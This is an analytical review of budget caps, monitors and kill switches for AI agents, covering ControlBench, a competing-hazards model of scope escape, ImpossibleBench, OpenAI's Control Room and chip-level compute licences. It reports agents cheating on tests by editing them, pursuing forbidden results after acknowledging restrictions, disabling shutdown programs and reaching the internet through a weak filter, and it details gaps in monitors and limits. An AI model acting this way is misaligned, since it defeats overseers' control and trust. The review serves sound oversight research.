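The safety ceiling limits what an agent can gain by persuading people, but people also set the ceiling, and an agent might try to influence them. In UK AISI's tests, a software maintainer resisted an agent that used fake identities. That is somewhat reassuring, but a scheme that depends on voters needs most of them to resist every time.

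### Alignment without control

Supporters of limits can accept much of this objection and reply that limits are meant to contain harm while nobody knows how to give agents the right goals or check that they have them. A spending cap restricts how much a dishonest agent can spend, even if it doesn't make the agent honest. Limits would still be needed if alignment improved, because an agent that usually behaves well may fail to stop when someone needs it to.

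Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue for the second part of this reply. They define a controllable system as one that people can still interrupt, redirect and constrain while it runs, and they treat controllability as separate from alignment. To test it, they built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks for agents, with 150 in each of six categories, such as keeping unauthorised access to a system, tampering with software that others rely on, and gathering information about internal systems. Language models drafted the tasks using common tricks for getting round safety training, and human reviewers revised them and chose the final set. Each task pairs a goal with a restriction that the agent should respect.

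The agents used GPT-5.2 and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, inside isolated containers that held fake passwords and keys. They could run commands, change files and use the web. One set-up had no added safeguards. A second, SafeSkills, added publicly available safety instructions. A third, AutoSkills, generated new safety instructions from the agents' earlier failures and supplied the relevant ones at the start of each session. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the agent made real progress towards the forbidden result, as judged by another model that read the full record of each session.

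| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63 | 58 | 59 |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93 | 90 | 91 |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75 | 71 | 72 |

The added instructions prevented at most about 45 failures in 900 tasks. In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction or added a warning, then kept working towards the forbidden result in another way.

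Even the small improvement is hard to attribute to the instructions. The agents without safeguards had up to 15 minutes per session and eight retries, while those with safeguards had ten minutes and five retries. Li and colleagues credit the added safeguards with the difference, but some of it may come from the shorter time limit, itself a resource limit, and their design can't separate the two effects.

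The results are also weak evidence that alignment and control are different. Most of the published examples are harmful requests in disguise, such as an instruction to add a key that gives someone permanent remote access. The restriction in a task can be implicit, so the agent may never be told to stop. A better-aligned model would presumably refuse more of these requests, so the failures seem to be at least partly failures of alignment. Biyani and colleagues test stopping more directly, and most models in their tests nearly always obeyed a signed order. Li and colleagues answer that alignment shapes what a system usually does, whereas control concerns what happens when that isn't good enough. This distinction is sound, but they support it more with argument than with data.

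ControlBench more clearly supports a narrower conclusion, that safety instructions are a poor substitute for enforcement. SafeSkills and AutoSkills are closer to soft limits than hard ones, because they rely on the model to follow what it reads. The experiment didn't deliberately vary budgets or use agents with known misaligned goals, so it can't show whether a hard limit would have contained the agents that ignored their instructions. Li and colleagues outline, but haven't built, a system in which every tool call passes through a layer that can block it or end the run.

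## Whether a smaller budget means a smaller risk

A smaller budget might reduce the risk even if an agent's goals stay the same, because an agent with fewer attempts has fewer chances to do something its operator didn't approve. Bouke (2026) expresses this argument as a formula in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. The formula also shows when a cap on attempts matters less than the agent's readiness to stop.

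### How risk builds up over attempts

Bouke treats a run as a series of attempts, which might be tool calls, turns or submitted answers. Each attempt can end the run in one of four ways:

- The agent finishes the job within its limits (probability *s*).
- The agent makes a safe stop, by declaring the job infeasible or handing it to a human (*g*).
- A monitor stops the agent (*d*).
- The agent escapes its scope, which means that one of its actions has an effect its operator didn't approve (*e*).

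If none of these happens, the agent makes another attempt. Statisticians call such probabilities competing hazards, because whichever ending comes first rules out the others, so an agent that has finished the job can't escape on a later attempt.

A scope escape can be far milder than a loss of control. An agent that pays a refund without approval has escaped its scope, even if the company recovers the money the same day. The formula therefore gives the chance that an agent escapes its scope, not the chance of a catastrophe.

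Let *h* = *s* + *g* + *d* + *e*, the chance that an attempt ends the run in any of the four ways. The chance that the run is still going after *t* − 1 attempts is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. Multiplying this by *e* gives the chance of an escape at attempt *t*, and adding up the first *K* attempts gives

*F*(*K*) = (*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*K*</sup>)

The fraction *e*/*h* is the share of endings that are escapes, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the run has ended by attempt *K*. A cap on attempts lowers only that chance.

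Suppose an unmonitored agent has a 1% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt. The table shows its chance of escaping with no safe stops and with a 10% chance of a safe stop at each attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Never stops safely | 10% chance of a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| 50 | 31.8% | 8.3% |
| No limit | 50% | 8.3% |

For the agent that never stops safely, halving the budget from ten attempts to five nearly halves the risk. With no limit, every run eventually ends, half of them in an escape. For the other agent, raising the cap beyond 50 attempts barely changes the risk, because nearly all of its runs have ended by then. To hold the first agent's risk to 8.3%, the operator would have to cap it at nine attempts. Safe stopping therefore matters more than the cap when budgets are large, though the cap can matter more when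 they are very small.

Both measures also reduce the number of jobs the agent finishes. As long as the hazards stay constant, finishes and escapes occur in the ratio *s* to *e*, whatever the cap and however often the agent stops. In this example, the agent finishes half of its jobs if it has no limit and never stops safely. It finishes only about 8% of them if the operator caps it at nine attempts or if it has a 10% chance of stopping safely at each attempt. The operator wants an agent that gives up on impossible jobs and persists with the others. On an impossible job, *s* is zero, so giving up doesn't reduce the number of jobs finished. With no limit, an agent that never gives up on such a job will eventually escape, while one with the 10% chance of stopping safely will escape about 9% of the time.

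An operator who is willing to accept a risk of *ε* can rearrange the formula to find the largest safe budget:

*K*<sub>max</sub> = ln(1 − *εh*/*e*) / ln(1 − *h*), rounded down

At a 5% risk, this allows five attempts for the agent that never stops safely and seven for the one that sometimes does. If *ε* is at least *e*/*h*, the operator doesn't need a cap, so someone who accepts a 10% risk could let the second agent run indefinitely.

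Adding agents can raise the risk quickly. An agent that has ten attempts and never stops safely has a 9.1% chance of escaping. If ten such agents behave independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 62%. Agents that share a model and a task may not be independent. Bouke shows that the combined risk could then be anywhere from 9.1%, if they all escape in the same runs, to 91%, if no two escape in the same run. Those bounds assume that the agents don't share what they find. Agents that share their findings, as those on the message board at OpenAI did, may change each other's chances of finishing, stopping and escaping.

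### When the chances change during a run

The formula assumes that the hazards are the same at every attempt, which may not be true of real agents. One agent might spend its first ten attempts on permitted routes and look for forbidden ones only after those fail. A cap of ten attempts would then remove the whole risk. Another agent might take a forbidden shortcut only if it sees one on its first attempt. A cap would not reduce the risk from that agent unless it prevented the agent from starting.

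Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) provide some evidence on this in *ImpossibleBench*. They took programming tasks from existing collections and changed the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions over the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them.

The models cheated on an average of 33% of one set of tasks when they could submit only once, and 38% when they could submit up to ten times and received a report on the failed tests after each submission. If every submission had carried a constant 33% chance of cheating and nothing else had ended the runs, about 98% of the runs would have included cheating by the tenth submission. Most of the models that were going to cheat on a task apparently did so at the first opportunity, so reducing the limit from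 ten submissions to one prevented little cheating. However, a model may take many steps before each submission, and a cap on those steps might have had a different effect.

The hazards can also depend on the budget itself if the agent knows what it is. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer questions with a search tool that the researchers could break. Each agent had eight actions. Three small models that knew this budget gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action when the tool was broken throughout. With a budget of 16 actions, they moved their answers to the sixteenth, made about twice as many calls to the broken tool, and got no more answers right.

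An operator who measures an agent's hazards with a budget of eight actions therefore can't assume that the hazards will be the same with a budget of four or 16. An agent that knows it is short of budget won't necessarily become more careful, either. Jarne Ornia and colleagues showed that an agent close to running out can have reason to gamble. In the formula, a smaller *K* never raises the risk by itself, but a smaller budget can raise the risk if it also raises *e*.

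### Giving agents a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tested something close to raising *g*. They told models that if they found an error in the task, they could submit a phrase asking for human help, which would end the run. On the same set of tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on ordinary tasks fell relatively little.

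For the two OpenAI models, the option to stop had a far larger effect than cutting the submission limit from ten to one did on average, though the comparison is inexact because the 5-point average covers all the models in the study. Bouke adds that besides making stopping possible, the option may have made the models less inclined to cheat once they read about it. An operator can easily add such an option and keep the cap as well.

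The wording of the prompt alone can also have a large effect. On a simpler set of the impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one prompt and 1% of the time under a stricter one that told it to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the instructions. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the harder tasks close to zero, but the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

But agents don't always stop when they have reason to. The agents Zhang and colleagues studied recognised that the broken tool's results were useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and otherwise nearly always kept searching. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. The rule worked when the surrounding program enforced it, so that after five useless results in a row the agent could only answer.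 Every model then got more questions right when the tool was broken, and the stopping point stayed the same when the budget doubled. Answering a question isn't quite a safe stop, but the same kind of rule could make an agent hand its task to a person.

Having a permitted way to deal with an impossible task may also explain the clearest result in this area. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on 14 office jobs, such as processing invoices and refunds. They compared the low reasoning setting, which limits how much the model thinks before acting, with the maximum setting. In every job, the agent had a queue of items to complete, but its rules made one of them impossible. For example, one invoice had no contract, and the rules required the agent to suspend it. The agent also had a tool that would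 have processed the invoice anyway, but it was forbidden to use it.

In 840 runs, no agent used the forbidden tool at either thinking setting, and agents produced about 43% fewer output tokens at the low setting. For this kind of work, less thinking saved money with no visible effect on safety. But with no violations at either setting, the experiment can't show which is safer. It rules out only differences in the violation rate of more than about 4 percentage points for one version of the model and 6 for the other.

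The strictest part of the test was also small, with only 30 runs in which the agent learned, while it could still use the forbidden tool, that doing so would count towards its target. Of these, 28 were at the maximum setting and two at the low one. None of the 30 runs had a violation, but by the method Xu and Wu use for their other figures, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

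Bouke explains the result by saying that the environment blocked the forbidden tool, which made a violation impossible. Xu and Wu describe a tool that would have worked, although they count only the calls the environment accepted. A simpler explanation is that the rules told the agent exactly what to do with the item it couldn't complete.

At OpenAI, where agents had impossible tasks and an open route to the internet, agents that thought less did misbehave less. By Bouke's reading of a chart in OpenAI's technical report, almost no agents joined the message board at the three lowest reasoning settings, compared with about 7% at the highest. Limiting how much an agent thinks may therefore matter little in routine work but more when the agent is stuck.

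### What the incident reports leave out

To use the formula, an operator needs estimates of *s*, *g*, *d* and *e*. Bouke checked whether published evidence could supply them, using 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step tests of AI agents from January 2025 to September 2026.

In 13 of the incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. Five reports don't mention stopping. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its task, but a faulty set-up ignored the command, and the model tried seven more times. A test that recorded only how that run ended would have counted it as an agent that never stops. These figures don't show how often agents stop safely in general, because an agent that stops before doing harm rarely leads to an incident report.

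Six of the incidents involved tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its limits, and in nine others the reports don't make clear whether it could. According to OpenAI's figures from the Hugging Face incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of the difference may be because agents make more attempts at tasks they can't solve. A cap would reduce the number of attempts, but not the likelihood that the agent breaks the rules on each one.

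Bouke also splits *e* into *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope and *b* is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Halving either one halves the risk of escape at each attempt. Training and instructions mainly affect *a*, while isolation and permissions mainly affect *b*. In 20 of the 22 incidents the surroundings let the action through, and 19 involved an open route to the internet. The reports don't give the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate *a* or *b* from them.

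Bouke cites one experiment, by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, that does separate attempts from successes. With one model, agents tried prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. An operator who saw only the success rate would think the agents were half as willing to break the rules as they were, and might be badly surprised by how often they succeeded on a less secure system.

The 102 tests have similar gaps. Of these, 87 record when an agent breaks its limits or instructions, but only 20 of those also treat a safe stop as a separate result. In 79 of the 102 tests, the researchers don't distinguish running out of budget from failing, so it's impossible to tell how many agents were still trying when the budget ended. In 90, they don't report whether the agent knew its budget, and the tests use 17 different units for an attempt. No test records everything the formula needs. Some of the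 coding is also uncertain, since a second reader agreed with the first only 55% of the time on whether the task in an incident was feasible, but the broad conclusion doesn't depend on a few disputed cases. At present, an operator can use the formula to compare measures but can't rely on it to calculate a safe budget.

### Harms that take one action

In *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Tencent varied conditions that correspond roughly to Bouke's *a* and *b*. They ran agents based on five models through simulated jobs in 16 areas, including email, databases, purchasing and refunds. Each job could be finished without breaking the rules. For each of 1,200 runs, they chose whether to put the agent under pressure, whether to leave its rules in its working memory, and whether to give it a tool it could use to break them. To remove the rules, they replaced the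 record of the agent's work with a summary that described its progress but left out what it was forbidden to do.

The table shows how often the agents did something unauthorised that took effect. Ying and colleagues call this loss of control, but their definition is close to Bouke's definition of a scope escape. Each figure comes from 300 runs.

| Agent's rules | Harmful tool unavailable | Harmful tool available |
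|---|---|---|
| Still in memory | 0% | 9.3% |
| Left out of the summary | 0% | 55% |

Pressure mattered less. When the rules were missing and the tool was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

Ying and colleagues then tested agents in ten new areas under pressure, with the rules missing and the harmful tool available. Agents did something unauthorised in 62% of 250 runs. When the researchers put the rules back and changed nothing else, agents did nothing unauthorised in another 250 runs. Agents also committed no violations in four of these areas when summaries kept the rules, but they did in 87% of runs when summaries omitted them.

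Most of the harmful acts were single steps, such as placing a binding order, disabling an account or permanently deleting records. A command to delete records might take an agent fewer than 100 tokens to write. If the operator cuts the agent's budget from 100,000 tokens to 10,000, the agent can still write that command many times. In these experiments the harmful tool became available only after the agent had done part of the job, so a very small budget might have run out first, but it would also have kept the agent from finishing the job.

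A tight limit on memory could even increase the risk. Agents summarise their work because a model can process only so much text at once, and an operator can save tokens by making them summarise more often. But each summary may leave out a rule the agent is supposed to follow. Ying and colleagues left the rules out on purpose, so their results don't show how often ordinary summaries omit them. An operator can largely avoid the problem by storing the rules separately and adding them back after each summary.

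For some of these harms, the operator can limit the resource that does the damage. If an agent that handles refunds can send at most 500 dollars a day, the company can't lose more than that to bad refunds in a day, however many tokens the agent uses. A limit like this doesn't work for deleting the only copy of a database, because a single deletion is too many. The operator has to withhold the permission or require a person's approval. In 600 runs without the harmful tool, the agents did nothing unauthorised.

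### Harms that take a lot of computing

Other harms take a long series of steps, such as the simulated 32-step network attack described earlier, and a smaller budget does reduce an agent's ability to cause them. In UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models attempted this attack and a shorter one, and each tenfold increase in the number of tokens they could use improved their performance by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. UK AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance was also still rising at 100 million tokens.

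Because of this pattern, an operator who wants to greatly reduce an agent's ability has to make a very large cut to its budget. If ten times the budget takes an agent 59% further, then cutting the budget by 90% reduces its progress by only about 37%, and halving the budget reduces it by much less.

A budget cut can still matter a great deal if it leaves an agent with less than a harmful task needs. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes an attack exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. More generally, the institute found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. The supplier agent's limit of 100,000 tokens would therefore rule out most harmful tasks that would take a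 person several hours, as long as the agent couldn't continue them in later runs.

UK AISI also estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete 80% of the time. It was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. An evaluator who tested a model with the smaller budget would therefore badly underestimate what it could do with the larger one. UK AISI acknowledges that its cap of 2.5 million tokens artificially lowers success rates, but keeps it because the models would otherwise succeed too often for the tests to measure their limits. To set a safe ceiling for an agent, evaluators would have to test it with at least the budget it will have in use.

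UK AISI found that extra tokens helped most on tasks where an agent can check its own results, for example by running a program or trying an attack. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Cutting a large budget to a moderate one would therefore reduce an agent's ability to hack much more than its ability to give medical advice, and may do little to prevent dangerous advice.

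A low dollar limit can still allow serious work. In tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI systems, UK AISI let each run use up to 50 million tokens. Agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that these runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A cap of $100 a run, which a company might consider careful, wouldn't have interrupted any of them.

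### How a fixed cap weakens over time

Even a cap that is low enough today may not stay low enough as models improve. On the simulated network attack, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with 10 million tokens. With the same number of tokens, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 steps, almost six times as many.

A limit in dollars also weakens because prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined data on model prices with data on how many tokens the models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. It focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

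If that rate held for two years, prices would fall by a factor of 25 to 100. An agent with a $100 limit could then do work that would have cost $2,500 to $10,000 when the operator set the limit. The operator would have to lower the limit to $1 to $4 to allow only the original amount of work.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of AI performance by a factor of about three each year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. A limit on computing power would therefore also weaken over time, though more slowly than a limit on money. At that rate, the same amount of computing would do about nine times as much after two years.

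These rates apply to the cheapest models that reach a given score. When Gundlach and colleagues included all the models in their data, prices fell only about half as fast. The cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because those models were larger and did more reasoning. Each year, a fixed budget therefore buys less use of the newest models, even though it buys more of what older models could do. The tests also consisted of questions and programming problems, so the price of a harmful ability could fall at a different rate.

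Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu built an index from over 21,000 listed prices and estimates that the price per token for a given level of model ability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The index didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The estimate is uncertain and depends on how Zhu measures ability.

The price per completed task would be more useful for judging a cap, because cheaper tokens don't help much if a newer model uses more of them. Zhu can't tell from the data whether this price rose or fell, mainly because the counts of tokens per task came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. Zhu therefore doesn't refute the faster estimates. Emberson and Roodman, for example, estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold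 a year since 2023, a figure that the research group Epoch AI also published in September 2026. Zhu's data on tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in their study.

The estimates also differ because they follow different prices. The table shows how much a 100-dollar limit would buy after two years, valued at the original prices, if each rate continued. Zhu warns against using the index as a forecast, so the figures only illustrate how much the choice of estimate matters.

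| What the estimate follows | Fall in price per year | Worth of a $100 limit after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the same models (Zhu) | 7% | $115 |
| Tokens at the same level of ability, across models on sale (Zhu) | 40% | $280 |
| The cheapest ways to reach a given test score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5 to 10 times | $2,500 to $10,000 |

An operator who keeps using the same model is closest to the first row, where the cap hardly weakens. The cap weakens mostly when the operator switches to a newer model. Zhu's index also fell mainly in the months when new models went on sale, and two months accounted for half of the total decline. Someone trying to do harm would look for the cheapest model that can do the job, so the last row is the better guide to that risk.

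An operator should therefore review a cap whenever the model changes, not just once a year. Before the switch, the operator could run the new model on a set of dangerous test tasks with the old budget and several smaller ones. If the old model needed 30 million tokens to complete an attack and the new one needs 8 million, a limit of 10 million no longer prevents the attack.

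## Whether limits can be enforced from outside the agent

Even a cap at the right level does nothing unless something stops the agent when it reaches the cap. An operator can rely on the agent to stop itself, or enforce the cap in the program that runs the agent, in the service that supplies the model, or in the chips the model runs on. The table lists these options from weakest to strongest.

| Where the limit sits | What it counts | Who can change it | What it misses |
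|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Whatever the agent keeps track of | The agent, by ignoring them | Anything the agent miscounts or hides |
| Software that runs the agent | Tokens, tool calls, time, money, sub-agents | The operator, and the agent if it can reach the program | Anything that doesn't pass through the program |
| Cloud or model provider | Requests, tokens and charges on its own service | The provider, and often the customer | Other providers, and copies of the model elsewhere |
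| Chip | Clock cycles or calculations | Whoever holds the signing key | Other chips, and what people do with the results |

Limits further down the table are harder for an agent to tamper with, but the mechanisms that enforce them have less information about what the agent is doing. For example, the program that runs the supplier agent can detect that the agent is about to change a record, while a simple meter on a chip can detect only that the chip is busy.

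### Instructions and contracts

Telling an agent its budget takes almost no effort and often reduces how much it uses, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a method called TALE, which makes a model aware of a token budget. TALE cut token use by 68% and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but models often exceeded the budget when it was tight.

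Ye and Tan combine instructions with a monitor, a program that checks the agent's use after each action and halts it at the limit. Their contract is a specification that the operator writes before the job starts:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

The seven parts state, in order, what the agent receives, what it must deliver, which tools and skills it may use, how much of each resource it may consume, how long it may run, what counts as success, and what ends the job. The job ends as soon as the agent reaches any one of its resource limits or runs out of time.

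Suppose the supplier agent has taken 13 steps in 20 minutes and spent $1. It has used 91% of its tokens, 26% of its tool calls, 33% of its time and 20% of its money. Ye and Tan measure an agent's overall use by the largest of these figures, here 91%. The average, about 43%, would understate how close the agent is to stopping.

Every contract ends in one of four recorded states: fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled from outside. Bouke found that most published tests don't distinguish running out of budget from failing, and such records would help with this. But there is no separate state for a safe stop.

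When an agent starts sub-agents, it gives each a contract of its own, and their budgets together may not exceed the parent's:

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *B*

Ye and Tan also suggest holding back 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. A parent agent with 100,000 tokens might keep 10,000 and give three sub-agents 30,000 each. If one of them finishes after using 18,000, the remaining 12,000 go back to the parent, which then has 22,000 to hand out. Sub-agents can start helpers under the same rule, so the original parent's budget covers all the agents, however many there are.

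Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents. All can limit how long an agent runs and how many rounds it works, but none has a monetary budget or a rule that ties sub-agents' budgets to the parent's. Docker's tool, which isn't one of the eight, has a limit in dollars and another on all agents' combined use.

### What the contract experiments tested

Ye and Tan tried their contracts on 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents attempted each problem once with a contract and once without. The contract gave them a budget of 50,000 tokens, three rounds and six calls to the model, and their prompts showed how much of it they had used. Without the contract, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no information about resources.

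| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean calls to the model | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The agents under contract used 90% fewer tokens and solved 37 problems instead of 42. If contracts made no difference to success, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 13% of the time (*p* = 0.13). The experiment therefore doesn't show that contracts reduce success, though a loss of 7 percentage points remains possible.

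The 50,000-token limit can't have stopped any of these runs, because none can have used more than about 30,000 tokens. The 70 runs under contract used a mean of 3,461 tokens, and the variance Ye and Tan report corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3,200. A single run above about 30,000 tokens would have made the variance larger than the one they report.

The saving must have come from the other differences between the two set-ups. The agents under contract made half as many calls, and each call averaged about 770 tokens, compared with about 3,800 without a contract. Calls were shorter partly because there were fewer rounds, and later calls carry more history. The agents may also have written less because their prompts reminded them of the budget, in which case a soft limit produced much of the saving.

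The clearest benefit was in the worst runs. Without a contract, the standard deviation of token use was about 73,000, more than twice the mean, so a few very large runs must have raised the average. Ye and Tan open with a real case where two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. If the agents spent at a steady rate, a $500 limit would have stopped them within three hours.

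Limits can help an agent finish a job or stop it too early. In a test with 24 urgent public messages, one agent without a contract limiting its resources kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while an agent with a contract finished the same job. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70% and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and more reasoning, they solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%.

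A further experiment tested budgets for sub-agents. For each of 50 topics, three agents in sequence researched the topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report, with a combined budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report that no run broke the rule on sub-agents' budgets, but the rule limits the tokens allotted to agents, not the tokens they use. In one run, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the other two had been allotted the remaining 60,000 and used them all, the three would have used 116,000 tokens without breaking the rule.

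Like the gateway described earlier, the monitor can count the tokens a call used only after the call ends. The program can reduce this problem by setting a maximum length for each reply and refusing any call that might use more tokens than remain. After 13 steps, the supplier agent has 9,000 tokens left and its next request needs about 14,000, so the program could refuse to send it.

Ye and Tan describe no test in which an agent tried to evade its limit, so their results are evidence about runaway loops rather than adversarial agents. An operator can change a contract by editing a file or a setting, and so can an agent with access to it, as the DeepSeek models showed when they disabled their shutdown programs. Running the monitor on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use, would prevent that. The monitor would still miss anything the agent did without going through it, such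 as using computing power on someone else's account.

### Control at the model provider

An agent that bypasses the program running it still has to request the model's next output. If the model runs on a provider's machines, the provider can refuse the request, as Anthropic's platform does when a session reaches its spending limit.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced on 9 November 2026, that tracks every job using a model across the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, sets out how it works:

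1. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, the job's code gets an ID from Control Room.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop, the engine refuses the request.

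One order therefore cuts a job off from every model it uses. OpenAI put the check in the engines because all research jobs depend on a few centrally managed routes to the models, whereas researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. A job still has to pass the check if its code is faulty or its agents have altered that code.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes OpenAI's statement that a job can make no further progress at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives a stop order. The system stores permissions briefly to handle the number of requests, which causes the delay, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second could produce 1,750 more tokens in 35 seconds, enough for several harmful commands.

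If Control Room fails or someone disables it, the engines refuse all requests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, this already applied to all research jobs with OpenAI's most advanced models at the time of the announcement, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose. An agent with access to the research infrastructure might try to start one, so the protection depends partly on how well those searches work.

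The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. In September 2026, an agent in training exploited a weak internet filter to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to end it. Someone stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the same delay.

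A month earlier, OpenAI had told its monitoring teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Even a team that follows this rule may take 50 times as long to decide on a stop as Control Room takes to carry it out. In serious cases, the monitoring system can order a stop by itself. This avoids the wait, but a false alarm can then end legitimate work.

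Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says it can already withdraw models quickly from its public services but, as Diario TI points out, doesn't say how quickly. Diario TI adds that nobody independent has checked the company's figures. OpenAI also decides which jobs to stop, so although Control Room is outside the agent, it is still controlled by the company that wants the agent's work.

As OpenAI describes it, Control Room decides whether a job may continue but doesn't limit how much the job may use. It could probably enforce a budget too, since every request it checks already carries the job's ID and an engine could add up the tokens. With or without a budget, it would miss ordinary programs that agents had left on other machines and any copy of the model running outside OpenAI.

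### A licence that the chip checks

A copy of a model that escapes its provider still needs chips. A compute licence would put the limit in the chips themselves, where neither the agent nor the chips' owner could easily remove it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives a detailed design for this idea, which other researchers had proposed as "offline licensing". The immediate purpose was to make smuggled or stolen chips useless, not to control agents.

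In Petrie's design, a regulator creates a small file containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number used to produce signatures nobody else can forge. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key in its firmware, the built-in software that starts it. It also checks that the file is for this chip and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If all three checks pass, the chip records the licence number, runs normally and counts down the cycles. At zero it halts until it receives another licence. The chip needs no internet connection to do this.

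Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a current AI chip, it would last just under a week. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that count calculations or memory transfers instead, and chips that slow down rather than stop when a licence runs out.

Petrie's meter can't measure each agent's use separately. A chip in a data centre may serve hundreds of agents at once, and it would use up its cycles at the same rate whether they were correcting addresses or attacking a network. The town's voting scheme requires an agent to have its own budget. To set that budget by metering chips, an operator would have to run the agent on its own chips or have chips with a much finer meter.

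The chip must also record which licences it has used, or its owner could use the same one forever. Petrie suggests doing this with tiny fuses that the chip can burn but not restore. Perhaps tens or hundreds of these fuses are unused. If a chip has 100 unused fuses, burns one for each licence and has a working life of five years, each licence has to last about 18 days. A regulator who stopped issuing licences might then have to wait up to 18 days for the chip to halt.

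Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that each chip prove it has used its old licences before its owner can get new ones. Licences with an expiry date would prevent this more directly, but the chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists a reliable clock as a requirement for that reason.

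### Guarantees on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design called flexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sees everything that goes in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can disable itself permanently. The authorities can update the rules, and the guarantee processor can stop the AI chip from working if the owner doesn't install updates regularly, for example every three months.

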